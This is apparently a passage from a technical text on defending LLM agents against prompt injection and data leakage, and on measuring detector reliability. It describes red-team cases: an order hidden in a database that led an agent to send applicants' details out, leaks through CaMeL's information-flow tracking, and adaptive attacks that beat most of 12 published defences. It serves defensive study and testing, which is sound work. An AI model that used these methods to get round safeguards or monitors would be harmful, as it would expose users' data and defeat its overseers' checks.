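Several designs protect sensitive information by withholding it from models that could reveal it. AirGapAgent, which *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes, uses one model to select the data a task requires and a second model to deal with outsiders. The second model receives only the selected data, so an outsider who manipulates it cannot get any other data from it. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that work from a computer's screen. A program on the user's machine scores each screen element for sensitivity and for relevance to the task, and removes what the agent does not need before anything goes to a remote model.

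The cost in usefulness can be small. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) found considerable room to remove private details from prompts without harming the answers, especially with more capable models. The protection depends on the judgement of whatever makes the selection. With AirGapAgent, that judgement is safer than it would be in the middle of a conversation, because the outsider has not spoken yet. A mailbox loses this advantage, since the data to select from already includes messages that outsiders wrote. (Some permission checkers for coding agents turn the idea round and hide tool results from the checker, to keep an attacker's text away from it.)

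Limiting the data a user gives an agent is not enough if the agent can fetch more. The customer in Cheong and colleagues' example gave the agent only three facts, but the agent could still open the account. When the researchers told agents to use only authorised sources, disclosure persisted in 77% of completed tasks and the share of tasks completed dropped to 30%. Checking each field of the form just before submission worked much better than this instruction, removing over 96% of unauthorised disclosures without lowering task success any further. Someone must still specify what the task authorises for such a check to work.

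The principle of least privilege gives a program only the access its task requires. If an agent logs in through an account that can't open the order history, it can't disclose that history, whatever the model outputs. This principle is hard to apply to agents because their tasks change with every request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user asking an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in a software project saying that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in one comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different rights, and a person or a system has to infer them from an ordinary sentence. If a model does that, the access limits are only as reliable as its inferences, and neither of the models that Noyan tested inferred rights well enough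 to meet the standard for enforcing its decisions.

Least privilege also helps little when the task requires private data, text from outsiders and a way to send information out, as the mail summary does.

### Separate models for reading and deciding

Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern for this case in 2023. One model plans the work and never receives untrusted text, while another reads that text and has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends the idea. Its planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. For the mail summary, the program would search for the project emails, pass them to the reading model and send the result to the manager. The attacker's order reaches only the reading model, which has no tools to carry it out, and the program's only sending step already contains the manager's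 address.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add an action to the plan, but the text can still affect the contents of the summary or choose between branches that the plan already contains. This matters a great deal for security functions such as judging whether a reported email is harmless. The verdict has to come from the model that reads the email, so an attacker who deceives that model still gets the wrong verdict under CaMeL. The design limits what the attacker can do with the error but does not reduce how often it occurs.

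Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured how CaMeL affects success on multi-step professional tasks that several agents share. Success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. For example, an agent asked to complete the tasks on today's to-do list cannot write the whole program before it has read the list.

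The same researchers showed that the guarantee can fail when agents call other agents. In their example, one agent reads job applications from a database, and a coordinating agent includes a summary of them in its instructions to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats these instructions as its user's request, so it follows an order hidden in the database as if the user had given it. It sent the applicants' details to an outside address, even though CaMeL protected each agent. The remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends data and instructions between agents through separate channels.

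On average, attacks from a standard set succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. But the attacks were not very demanding, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL.

### Fixed rules on information flow

A plan that sends mail only to the manager may still send the manager something confidential. Information-flow control deals with this by attaching a label to every piece of data and carrying the label along to whatever the system derives from it. In one version, the label lists the people who may read the data, and anything derived from several sources may go only to people on all of their lists. If a message draws on sources *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the program sends it only if

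recipients ⊆ readers(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(*x*ₙ)

Suppose the employee, a colleague and the manager are allowed to read the project emails, but the search also turns up a message about the employee's health that only the employee and the personnel department are allowed to read. The employee is the only person on both lists, so the program refuses to send the summary to the manager. It would refuse even if the summary did not mention health, because the labels depend on the sources, not on what the summary says. This makes the rule safe, but it also blocks harmless summaries.

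To keep agents usable, designers allow exceptions. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a common one, which lets data go to a person outside the list if no untrusted text could have influenced the decision to send it. The employee can then ask the assistant to forward the health message to the manager. The exception stops outsiders from stealing data, but it doesn't stop an assistant from sharing too much without their influence. In one of Guo and colleagues' cases, an agent working for a recruiter sent a hiring manager a sensitive background check that the task did not call for. The exception would have allowed this if the system counted the recruiter's own documents as trusted.

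*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites reductions of up to 30% in completed tasks under fixed rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a larger drop on the banking tasks, where turning on CaMeL's rules cut the success rate to 37.5%, about half of what it had been. FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues, reduces this loss by letting the planning model choose when to look at untrusted text, though doing so restricts its later actions. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules, but 6.3% fewer with the rules off because of its added complexity.

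Kolluri and colleagues object that these comparisons make agents without rules look better than they are, because in practice those agents have to stop and ask a person before doing anything important. An agent with rules only has to ask when an action would break one. Their own agent, Prudentia, plans around the rules and cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving each action. But a user who approves a malicious email without reading it lets the attacker take ten actions instead of one.

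The rules protect secrets only if the software tracks every information flow, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged. An attacker who could influence the program could therefore use a variable still marked as public to learn whether a bank balance exceeds some amount. CaMeL also retries after its rules block an action, and each attempt reveals one more bit about the secret by whether it is blocked.

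Garby and colleagues responded by designing a small programming language for agents and proving, with a computer checking every step, that secret or untrusted data cannot influence what an outsider observes, apart from whether the program finishes. A plan can "endorse" untrusted data, which means treating it as trusted, but the integrity guarantee does not cover endorsed data. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without its rules, and only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, which the attacker had replaced. Rules about where data comes from cannot prevent such attacks, because the user asked the agent to follow those instructions.

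### Whether a proof has anything to rest on

A security proof starts from a trusted computing base, a component that the attacker cannot influence. Christodorescu and colleagues mention a processor feature that always prevents anything stored in memory reserved for data from running, so a proof can assume that it never runs. A model trained never to reveal salaries withholds them only with some probability, which depends on the wording of the request, and the attacker chooses the wording. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that building provable defences on such a component is "perhaps impossible".

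Cryptographers also rely on unproved assumptions, such as the difficulty of certain mathematical problems, but they can state these assumptions exactly, and anyone can try to refute them. Nobody has an equally exact definition of what it means for a model to be discreet. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their proposal and think it is partly unavoidable, because a request in ordinary language does not define a precise function to prove anything about.

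This argument is convincing against making the model the guard, but much weaker against designs that leave the model out of the trusted base. Garby and colleagues prove that a plan that endorses nothing can do only what the tools' own checks permit, even if an attacker controls the model completely. The proof relies on ordinary software and on people who label the data correctly. If the company lets a model assign the labels because nobody has time to go through a million old emails, the trusted base again includes the model's judgement.

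A buyer can find out how much depends on the model by assuming an attacker writes all of its output, then listing what could leave the company. With the mail assistant described at the start, the attacker could send the entire mailbox to anyone. If a fixed plan sends mail only to the manager, the attacker could send only what the search returned, and only to the manager. If the company also enforces the readers' lists without exceptions, the manager receives only what they were already allowed to read.

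## Building a test and working out how much it proves

Nobody can work out a learned system's error rates from its design, so someone has to collect cases, run the system on them and count the mistakes. Researchers have tested learned attack detectors this way since the 1990s, often with excellent results, yet for a long time hardly any organisation used the detectors.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain this gap in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper about software that learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything unusual. They argued that finding attacks is harder than the tasks machine learning was known for. An online shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but every false alarm from a detector takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do far more damage. Learning algorithms are good at recognising things that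 resemble their examples, but these detectors were supposed to find attacks nobody had seen before. Network traffic also varies so much that unusual events are common, and most are harmless. When a detector correctly flagged something unusual, an analyst still had to work out whether it was an attack.

Sommer and Paxson also criticised how detectors were tested. Companies rarely share their network traffic because it is full of private information, so researchers reused a few public datasets. The best known came from a simulated military network of the late 1990s. A detector could do very well on that traffic and still be useless on a real network in 2010.

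Language models weaken part of this argument, though the problem with test data remains. Their training data includes a great many phishing emails, and they can give an analyst an explanation of what looks wrong with a message instead of just marking it as unusual.

### Common faults in test data

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten faults and found at least three in every paper. They also wrote to the papers' authors, and all 49 who replied agreed that their own work might have at least one of the faults.

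The most common fault was sampling bias, in which the test cases differ from those the system will meet in use. It affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Arp and colleagues demonstrated the effect on two detectors of malicious Android apps. They first combined harmless apps from Google's store with malicious ones from Chinese stores. Researchers can easily do this by accident, because many of the clearly malicious apps in the main public collection come from Chinese stores. When they replaced the malicious apps with ones from Google's store, the miss rate of the better detector, Drebin, rose from 3.6% to 15.4%, and that of the other rose from 11.7% to 26.6%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the software had partly learned to tell the stores apart. Drebin's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so the problem was hard to see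 from accuracy alone.

A company can make the same mistake by taking malicious emails from a public collection and harmless ones from its own mailboxes. A system could then get a perfect score by looking for the company's name.

Wrong labels were less common, but they matter a great deal when the requirement is strict. Suppose a team labels 1,000 emails as attacks, but 20 of them are clumsy newsletters. A perfect system would let the newsletters through, and the test would show a miss rate of 2%, which is 20 times the 0.1% that the directors allowed. The team can correct this by rereading every apparent miss, since there are only a few. The opposite error is worse because it is harder to find. If the team has labelled 20 attacks as harmless, a system that lets them through is marked correct, and the team would have to reread every email labelled harmless to discover the mistake. These are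 likely to be the most convincing attacks, because they have already fooled the labellers.

A test can use an unrealistic base rate, such as half attacks, provided the team measures the miss rate on the attacks and the false-alarm rate on the harmless cases, then calculates precision using the base rate in its own setting. It is a mistake to take precision, or any score that depends on it, directly from the test results.

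Arp and colleagues found "data snooping" in 73% of the papers. In data snooping, a system's developers use information they would not have in practice, for example by adjusting the alarm threshold on the test cases. A common form is training the system on data more recent than the test cases.

### Testing in order of time

A detector that a company installs in January has to recognise malware that criminals write in June. Many researchers tested detectors by mixing several years of apps together and splitting them at random into training and test sets, so the detectors had already trained on some malware as new as the test cases. Malware comes in families of close variants, and a detector that has seen one member will often recognise the others.

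In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much this helps, using about 130,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They compared random shuffling with training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from the next two years. They estimated that about 10% of Android apps are malicious, but also tried 90%, which is close to the share in one of the original studies. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number, where 1 is perfect.

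| Test | Drebin, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | Drebin, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps shuffled at random | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

When malware makes up a realistic share of the apps, training only on earlier apps and testing on later ones sharply lowers both scores. When 90% of the apps are malware, the order hardly matters, because a high F1 score is easy to get. A program that called every app malicious would score 0.95. The unrealistic share of malware therefore hid the effect of training on apps newer than the test apps, and MaMaDroid's original paper could report scores of up to 0.99.

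In the extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the work on twice as many apps over five years and again found that performance could fall by up to half. They also tested detectors of malicious Windows programs and PDF files, where the malware changed less over time. Regular retraining kept performance steadier.

Even these results may be too favourable. Both studies counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did. They left out the apps in between, about 13% of the collection in the earlier study, to avoid penalising detectors designed around a different cut-off. But Arp and colleagues advise against removing uncertain cases from a test, and they are right, since a system in use has to decide those cases too.

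### Whether research on language models repeats the faults

Language models are trained on much of the public internet, so a model's training data may include any public test case that is older than the model. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that eight leading conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one of nine faults. In 65% of the papers, test data had leaked into the training data or probably had. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the faults found in them.

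To measure the effect of leakage, Evertz and colleagues added a fifth of the test cases to the training data of models that look for vulnerable code. F1 scores rose by 0.08 to 0.11, and adding more test cases raised them further, almost in proportion. A gain that large could easily put a mediocre product first in a comparison.

The most common fault, found throughout 74% of the papers, was failing to specify the exact model tested. Evertz and colleagues ran the same hate-speech detector on two releases that OpenAI sold as GPT-4, and one missed 18% of the hateful posts while the other missed 59%. A buyer who read that "GPT-4" misses 18% could have received the release that missed 59%.

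These papers are two or three years old, and some researchers have become more careful. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of easy questions, uses newly written questions and keeps about 80% of them private. But the audit by Abbasi and colleagues showed that unrealistic base rates are still common in 2026.

### Collecting the cases

For the company whose staff report 1,000 suspicious emails a month, 100 of them attacks, a sound test would use every report from several consecutive months, all later than the end of the model's training data. The company would use earlier months to choose the prompt and the threshold, and would settle both before looking at the test months. Three months of reports would include 300 attacks and 2,700 harmless emails.

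Two analysts should label each message without seeing the system's verdict, to avoid automation bias. If they can't agree on whether six of the 300 supposed attacks are real, and the system lets through only those six, its miss rate on the test is between 0% and 2%. The team should report that range instead of excluding the six messages.

The analysts should also note which messages belong to the same campaign. The 300 attacks might come from only 40 senders, and a system that recognises one copy of a message will probably recognise the next.

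The result will apply only to messages that employees report. If the company later uses the system to check all incoming mail, it will need a new test.

### The rule of three

Suppose the system catches every attack in the test. Its miss rate may still be above zero, because a system that misses a few attacks in a thousand can easily get through a short test without a mistake. If the true miss rate is *m* and the *n* attacks are independent of one another, the chance of catching them all is

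(1 − *m*)ⁿ

The usual convention is to rule out any miss rate at which this chance would be below 5%. The highest rate that remains is the solution of (1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *m*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *m*, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so

*m* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, if the system catches all 300 attacks, the company can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 attacks with no misses.

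Small tests prove very little. If a trial contains 11 malicious emails and the system catches all of them, the true miss rate could still be 24%, since a system that bad would have about a 5% chance of the same perfect score. (The exact formula gives 24%. The shortcut gives 27%, because it's only accurate for small rates.)

"95% confidence" means that software with a miss rate above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing the whole test, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains. It does not mean that the miss rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. If 20 vendors with a miss rate of exactly 0.1% each take the 3,000-attack test, one of them will pass on average. A team that keeps trying new prompts on the same cases until one passes may likewise have passed by chance.

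The test can also be unfair to good systems. A system with a true miss rate of 0.05%, twice as good as the limit requires, has only a 22% chance of catching 3,000 attacks in a row. The company can give it a better chance by allowing a few misses in a longer test:

| Misses allowed | Attacks needed to show a miss rate below 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.01% |
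|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,750 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% | over 99% |

The company has to choose a row before the test starts. If it plans to allow no misses, sees one and then extends the test to 4,750 attacks, a bad system gets two chances to pass, so its overall chance of passing can exceed 5%.

Few companies have 3,000 attacks to test with. The company that set the 0.1% limit expects 200 serious attempts on its accounts a year, so it would need 15 years to collect that many. It could borrow cases from other companies or have people write attacks, but either would change the test population. Adding a second control that catches half of what the system misses would halve the number of attacks needed. Otherwise, the directors have to accept that they can't show the system meets the limit they set.

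False alarms are much easier to measure. The million-event detector needed a false-alarm rate near 0.001%. Under the rule of three, the test requires 300,000 harmless events without an alarm, which is less than a day's traffic. But a single backup job can produce thousands of nearly identical events, so a day without alarms provides far fewer independent cases than events.

### Repeated tries and new cases

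A team with only 300 attack scenarios may be tempted to run each one ten times and report 3,000 catches. The repeats have some value, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. However, a model that catches an attack once will usually catch it again. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, that estimates how many independent observations a group of related ones is worth. For *k* tries of one scenario whose outcomes have correlation *r*,

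effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten tries at a scenario count as 1.8 independent cases. The 3,000 catches then count as about 550, which shows only that the miss rate is below roughly 0.55%. Running each scenario a thousand times would hardly help, because one scenario can never count as more than 1/*r* independent cases, which is two here. The formula is designed for averages, so it is only a rough guide for rare misses.

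*Humanity's First Exam* reports recent measurements on 136 families of four questions. Each family has an original question and three variants that need the same skill, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times on 18 models. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. If its tries had been independent, it would have got a question right four times in a row 91.5% of the time. The actual figure was 97.5%, because it nearly always got the same questions wrong. For this model, asking the same question again added almost no information.

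Variants of a question added much more information than repeat runs. Among the 12 best models, failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others, with a correlation between 0.09 and 0.20. By Kish's formula, four variants provide about as much information as 2.5 to 3.1 independent questions. A team that can do 3,000 runs should therefore rewrite each attack several times, changing the names, layout and pretext, before running any version twice. Attacks are more complicated than these questions, so the team should measure the correlation in its own results.

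Kelly and colleagues designed the exam to show the difference between getting something right once and getting it right every time. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try. Each family of questions had four variants, which the models tried four times each, and on average these five models got all 16 answers right in only 85.8% of families. Small differences between models grow under this standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families, though part of that gap was due to refusals to answer.

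When an attacker sends the same message to many people, an email filter has to stop every copy. If the filter has an independent 90% chance of stopping each copy and the attacker writes to 20 employees, at least one copy gets through 88% of the time. If the filter instead stops every copy of 90% of messages and no copies of the other 10%, the attacker succeeds with only 10% of messages. Both filters have a 10% miss rate per email. Whoever sets the requirement should therefore specify whether it applies to each email or to each campaign, meaning all copies of a message. If it applies to each campaign, testing the filter repeatedly on the same message provides useful evidence.

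The exam's failure rates are too high to use as estimates for ordinary easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several slightly older models got wrong. They also found that 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image. Extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text, so a company that receives attack emails with the message hidden in a picture or QR code should test the system on those emails separately.

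### Failure rates too low to test

Testing takes impractically long when the reliability requirement is very strict. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control program that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this requirement would fail about once every ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail, and with 10,000 copies running at once they would still wait 114 years.

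Most security functions have much looser limits, and a computer can process a year of email in far less time. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for a system that acts rarely in use and runs quickly in a test. But an email team doesn't have enough attacks to test with. Suppose a mail assistant receives 1,000 messages with hidden instructions a year, any of which could expose the mailbox, and the directors will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of that in a year. The miss rate then has to be below one in a million, and showing this would take three million different attacks. No company has that many, so the team should look for a design in which a miss does less harm.

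Another approach is to fix each failure as it appears and keep testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show why this brings diminishing returns. After 40 failures in one military command system, engineers had tested for 22 times as long as the average time between failures they had reached. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

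A fix may also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to rule this out. This matters even more for learned systems because the effects of retraining are so unpredictable. Strictly speaking, a vendor's update resets the count of clean cases to zero. A company that needs 30 months to collect 3,000 attacks would never finish testing a product that changes every month, unless it stores the old attacks and runs every new version on them. Even then, it has to watch for leakage, because the vendor may train on the stored attacks if the company reports which ones the product missed.

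### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three ignores everything a company knew before the test. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge by starting from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible miss rates, and updating it with the results. An assessor who began by treating every miss rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then saw the system catch 3,000 attacks in a row should give only about even odds that it will catch all of the next 3,000.

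Nobody believes that every failure rate is equally likely, but a more favourable prior lets the assessor assume what the test was supposed to show. Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise in which the assessor states only those beliefs that earlier evidence supports. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes it, the method takes the most pessimistic result from all the priors that fit those beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) gives the protection systems of nuclear power plants and autonomous vehicles as examples of software for which assessors must justify such beliefs.

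In a simple version, the assessor starts with confidence *c* that the miss rate is no higher than some value *a*, and wants to show that it is below the limit *m*. The worst case is that the rate is exactly *a* if the assessor is right, and only just above *m* if the assessor is wrong, because a system just above the limit is the hardest to expose. After *n* independent attacks without a miss, the confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

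*c*(1 − *a*)ⁿ / [*c*(1 − *a*)ⁿ + (1 − *c*)(1 − *m*)ⁿ]

For a limit of 0.1%, this gives the following numbers of attacks:

| What the assessor believes before the test | Attacks without a miss needed for 95% confidence in 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 90% sure the rate is at most 0.01% | about 830 |
| 90% sure the rate is at most 0.05% | about 1,500 |
| 50% sure the rate is at most 0.05% | about 5,900 |
| 90% sure the rate is at most 0.1% | no number is enough |

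In the last row, the assessor has no reason to think that the system is any better than the limit. In the worst case, the system is then either exactly at the limit or very slightly above it, and no test can tell these apart. The third row requires more attacks than the rule of three because it supports a stronger claim, which gives a probability about the system itself and not only about the test.

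Strong earlier evidence can therefore cut the test by half or more, but it's hard to get for a learned system. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests* gives an example of a 90% belief that rests partly on a strict engineering standard the developers had to follow. A language model's developers follow no procedure known to produce a particular miss rate on phishing. A company might use results from the previous version or from a similar company, but would find it difficult to justify 90% confidence with them. Careful engineers also tend to be overconfident. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) observes that expensive analyses supporting claims that accidents are extremely improbable are often wrong. Since going from 90% to 50% confidence nearly quadruples the number of attacks in the table, an assessor should work out the number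 at both levels before asking for a shorter test.

### Two checks in a row

A company might hope to avoid the large test by using two weaker systems. If each misses 10% of attacks, and an attack has to get past both, it seems that only 1% should succeed. But 10% × 10% is the right calculation only if the second system is no more likely than usual to miss the attacks that the first one missed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. With miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ and a correlation *r* between the errors,

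joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

If two systems each miss 10% of attacks, the chance that both miss an attack is 1% plus 9% times the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 1, they miss the same attacks, so the second system adds no protection.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation for 15 open models that judged true and false statements. When they read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, the correlation averaged 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. At those correlations, the two systems in the example would have joint miss rates of 4.2% and 3.3%, respectively. Buying the second system from another vendor helps a little, but halving one system's miss rate would help more. It would lower the joint rate to about 2.9% even at the higher correlation. In their own data, both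 models accepted 9.8% of false statements within families and 8.9% across them, and this small difference reversed when they read the models another way.

Adding more models to a panel soon stops helping. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By Kish's formula, their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and a panel of similar models, however large, could not exceed 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

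Kohli's models are now old, but the problem may be worse with better models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. The pattern also appears among the late-2026 models in *Humanity's First Exam*, where 15 of the 18 failed the same version of one spatial puzzle but made few mistakes on the other three. None of these studies measured errors on real attacks, so a company can't simply put their correlations into the formula.

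How the company combines the verdicts also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, less than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but an exam-taker can't tell which model to believe. A security team, however, can block a message if any check flags it, so an attack succeeds only if every check misses it. This causes more false alarms, since fifteen checks that each block 1% of harmless mail could together block up to 15%.

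A model and a written rule, such as one that holds any request to pay into a new bank account, might share fewer errors than two models do, but the company shouldn't assume that the model's errors are independent of the rule's. Engineers in the 1980s hoped that separate teams writing the same program would make different mistakes, but Butler and Finelli objected that no experiment could confirm this at the very low failure rates that aircraft require.

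Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to detect some shared errors without labelled cases. They give two models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, both are wrong about the same statement, whichever one is true. A company could try something similar by asking two systems whether an email is malicious and, separately, whether it is harmless. Passing this test would not rule out shared errors, because two systems that consistently call a malicious email harmless do not contradict themselves.

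The company can avoid estimating the correlation by testing the two checks as one system. It runs both on the same attacks and counts only the attacks that get past both. If none of 300 independent attacks gets past both, the company can be 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below about 1%, however strongly the errors are correlated. To show a joint rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, it still needs 3,000 independent attacks, none of which gets past both.

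## Testing against attackers who adapt to the defence

The sample sizes above assume that the attacks in a test resemble the attacks to come. An attacker who searches for a message that the filter misses breaks this assumption, because the search determines which messages arrive. If a filter misses 1% of attack messages and each try is independent, the chance that the attacker finds a miss within *k* tries is

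1 − 0.99ᵏ

If a defence misses 1% of attacks and each try is independent, an attacker has about a 10% chance of getting at least one message through after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. The attacker can then send the working message to everyone, and the 1% miss rate no longer applies. Lowering the miss rate to 0.1% raises the number of tries needed for a 95% chance from 300 to 3,000, which a program can make in an afternoon if nobody stops it.

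In practice, attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attacker got through the model's safeguards 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have succeeded 38% of the time after ten and 99% after 100. Later attempts probably added less because some targets were much harder than others, and the attacker kept failing on those.

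*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compared an attacking model that wrote each attack independently with one that saw how the target had responded before writing the next. Given the same number of tries, the model succeeded more often when it could see the responses, especially when it had many tries. To find out what 100 tries would achieve, a company therefore needs a test with 100 tries, because it can't calculate the answer from the result of one.

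### Twelve published defences

About a decade ago, researchers studying image classifiers learned that simple attacks could break most published defences when adapted to them. But developers of language-model defences largely went back to testing against fixed collections of known attacks. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to eight such defences and got past each one more than half the time.

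Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same to 12 defences, with more resources. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injections and others jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

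The team used four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient attack uses the model's internal calculations to work out which changes of wording bring it closer to the attacker's goal.
- A reinforcement-learning attack trains a second model to write attacks and rewards it when they work.
- A search attack keeps a pool of promising attacks and has a language model rewrite them, for up to 800 tries per scenario.
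- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues picked the automated attacks they thought most likely to beat each defence and checked the successes by hand. The table gives the best automated result against each defence.

| How the defence works | Defence and share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting over 95%, Prompt Sandwiching over 95%, RPO 98% |
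| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor 90% or more, PIGuard 71% |
| Uses a check whose details the attacker does not know | Data Sentinel 100%, MELON 95% |

MetaSecAlign's developers reported that 2% of attacks succeeded on the AgentDojo benchmark, where the search attack later succeeded 96% of the time. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model still takes the same actions. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of how it works and 95% of the time with one. Keeping the design secret helped somewhat, but a company can't rely on secrecy when the design is in a published paper.

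People did better than the programs. Contestants beat all 40 challenges, for an average of $500 in prize money per challenge. On 29 scenarios that the search attack also tried, people collectively succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them started independently and the search started once, but the best individual still succeeded in 75%. Most submissions failed. In one challenge that combined Prompt Sandwiching with a version of GPT-5 Mini, only 0.3% of them worked. A company that judged this defence by the average submission would have rated it highly, even though contestants beat it.

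The study's results are strong evidence that a low success rate for fixed attacks is a very poor guide to how a defence will perform against an adaptive attacker. They don't show that every defence must fail. The team left out CaMeL and similar designs, which fix the plan before the model reads untrusted text, because its attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. The models tested are also from 2025.

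A fixed test may not identify the better product. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested defences against both fixed and adaptive attacks, and on one model the stronger of two defences depended on which test was used. The gap between the tests also varies, so a buyer can't correct a fixed result by multiplying it by a standard factor. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the success rate of the best attack on a small model, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when attackers could adapt.

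### AI systems as attackers

Skilled people are expensive, so few companies could afford a contest for every new version of a product. AI systems can now do much of this work. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants such as Claude Code read the code of three defences, including Data Sentinel and MELON, found their hidden assumptions and wrote attacks tailored to them. This raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%.

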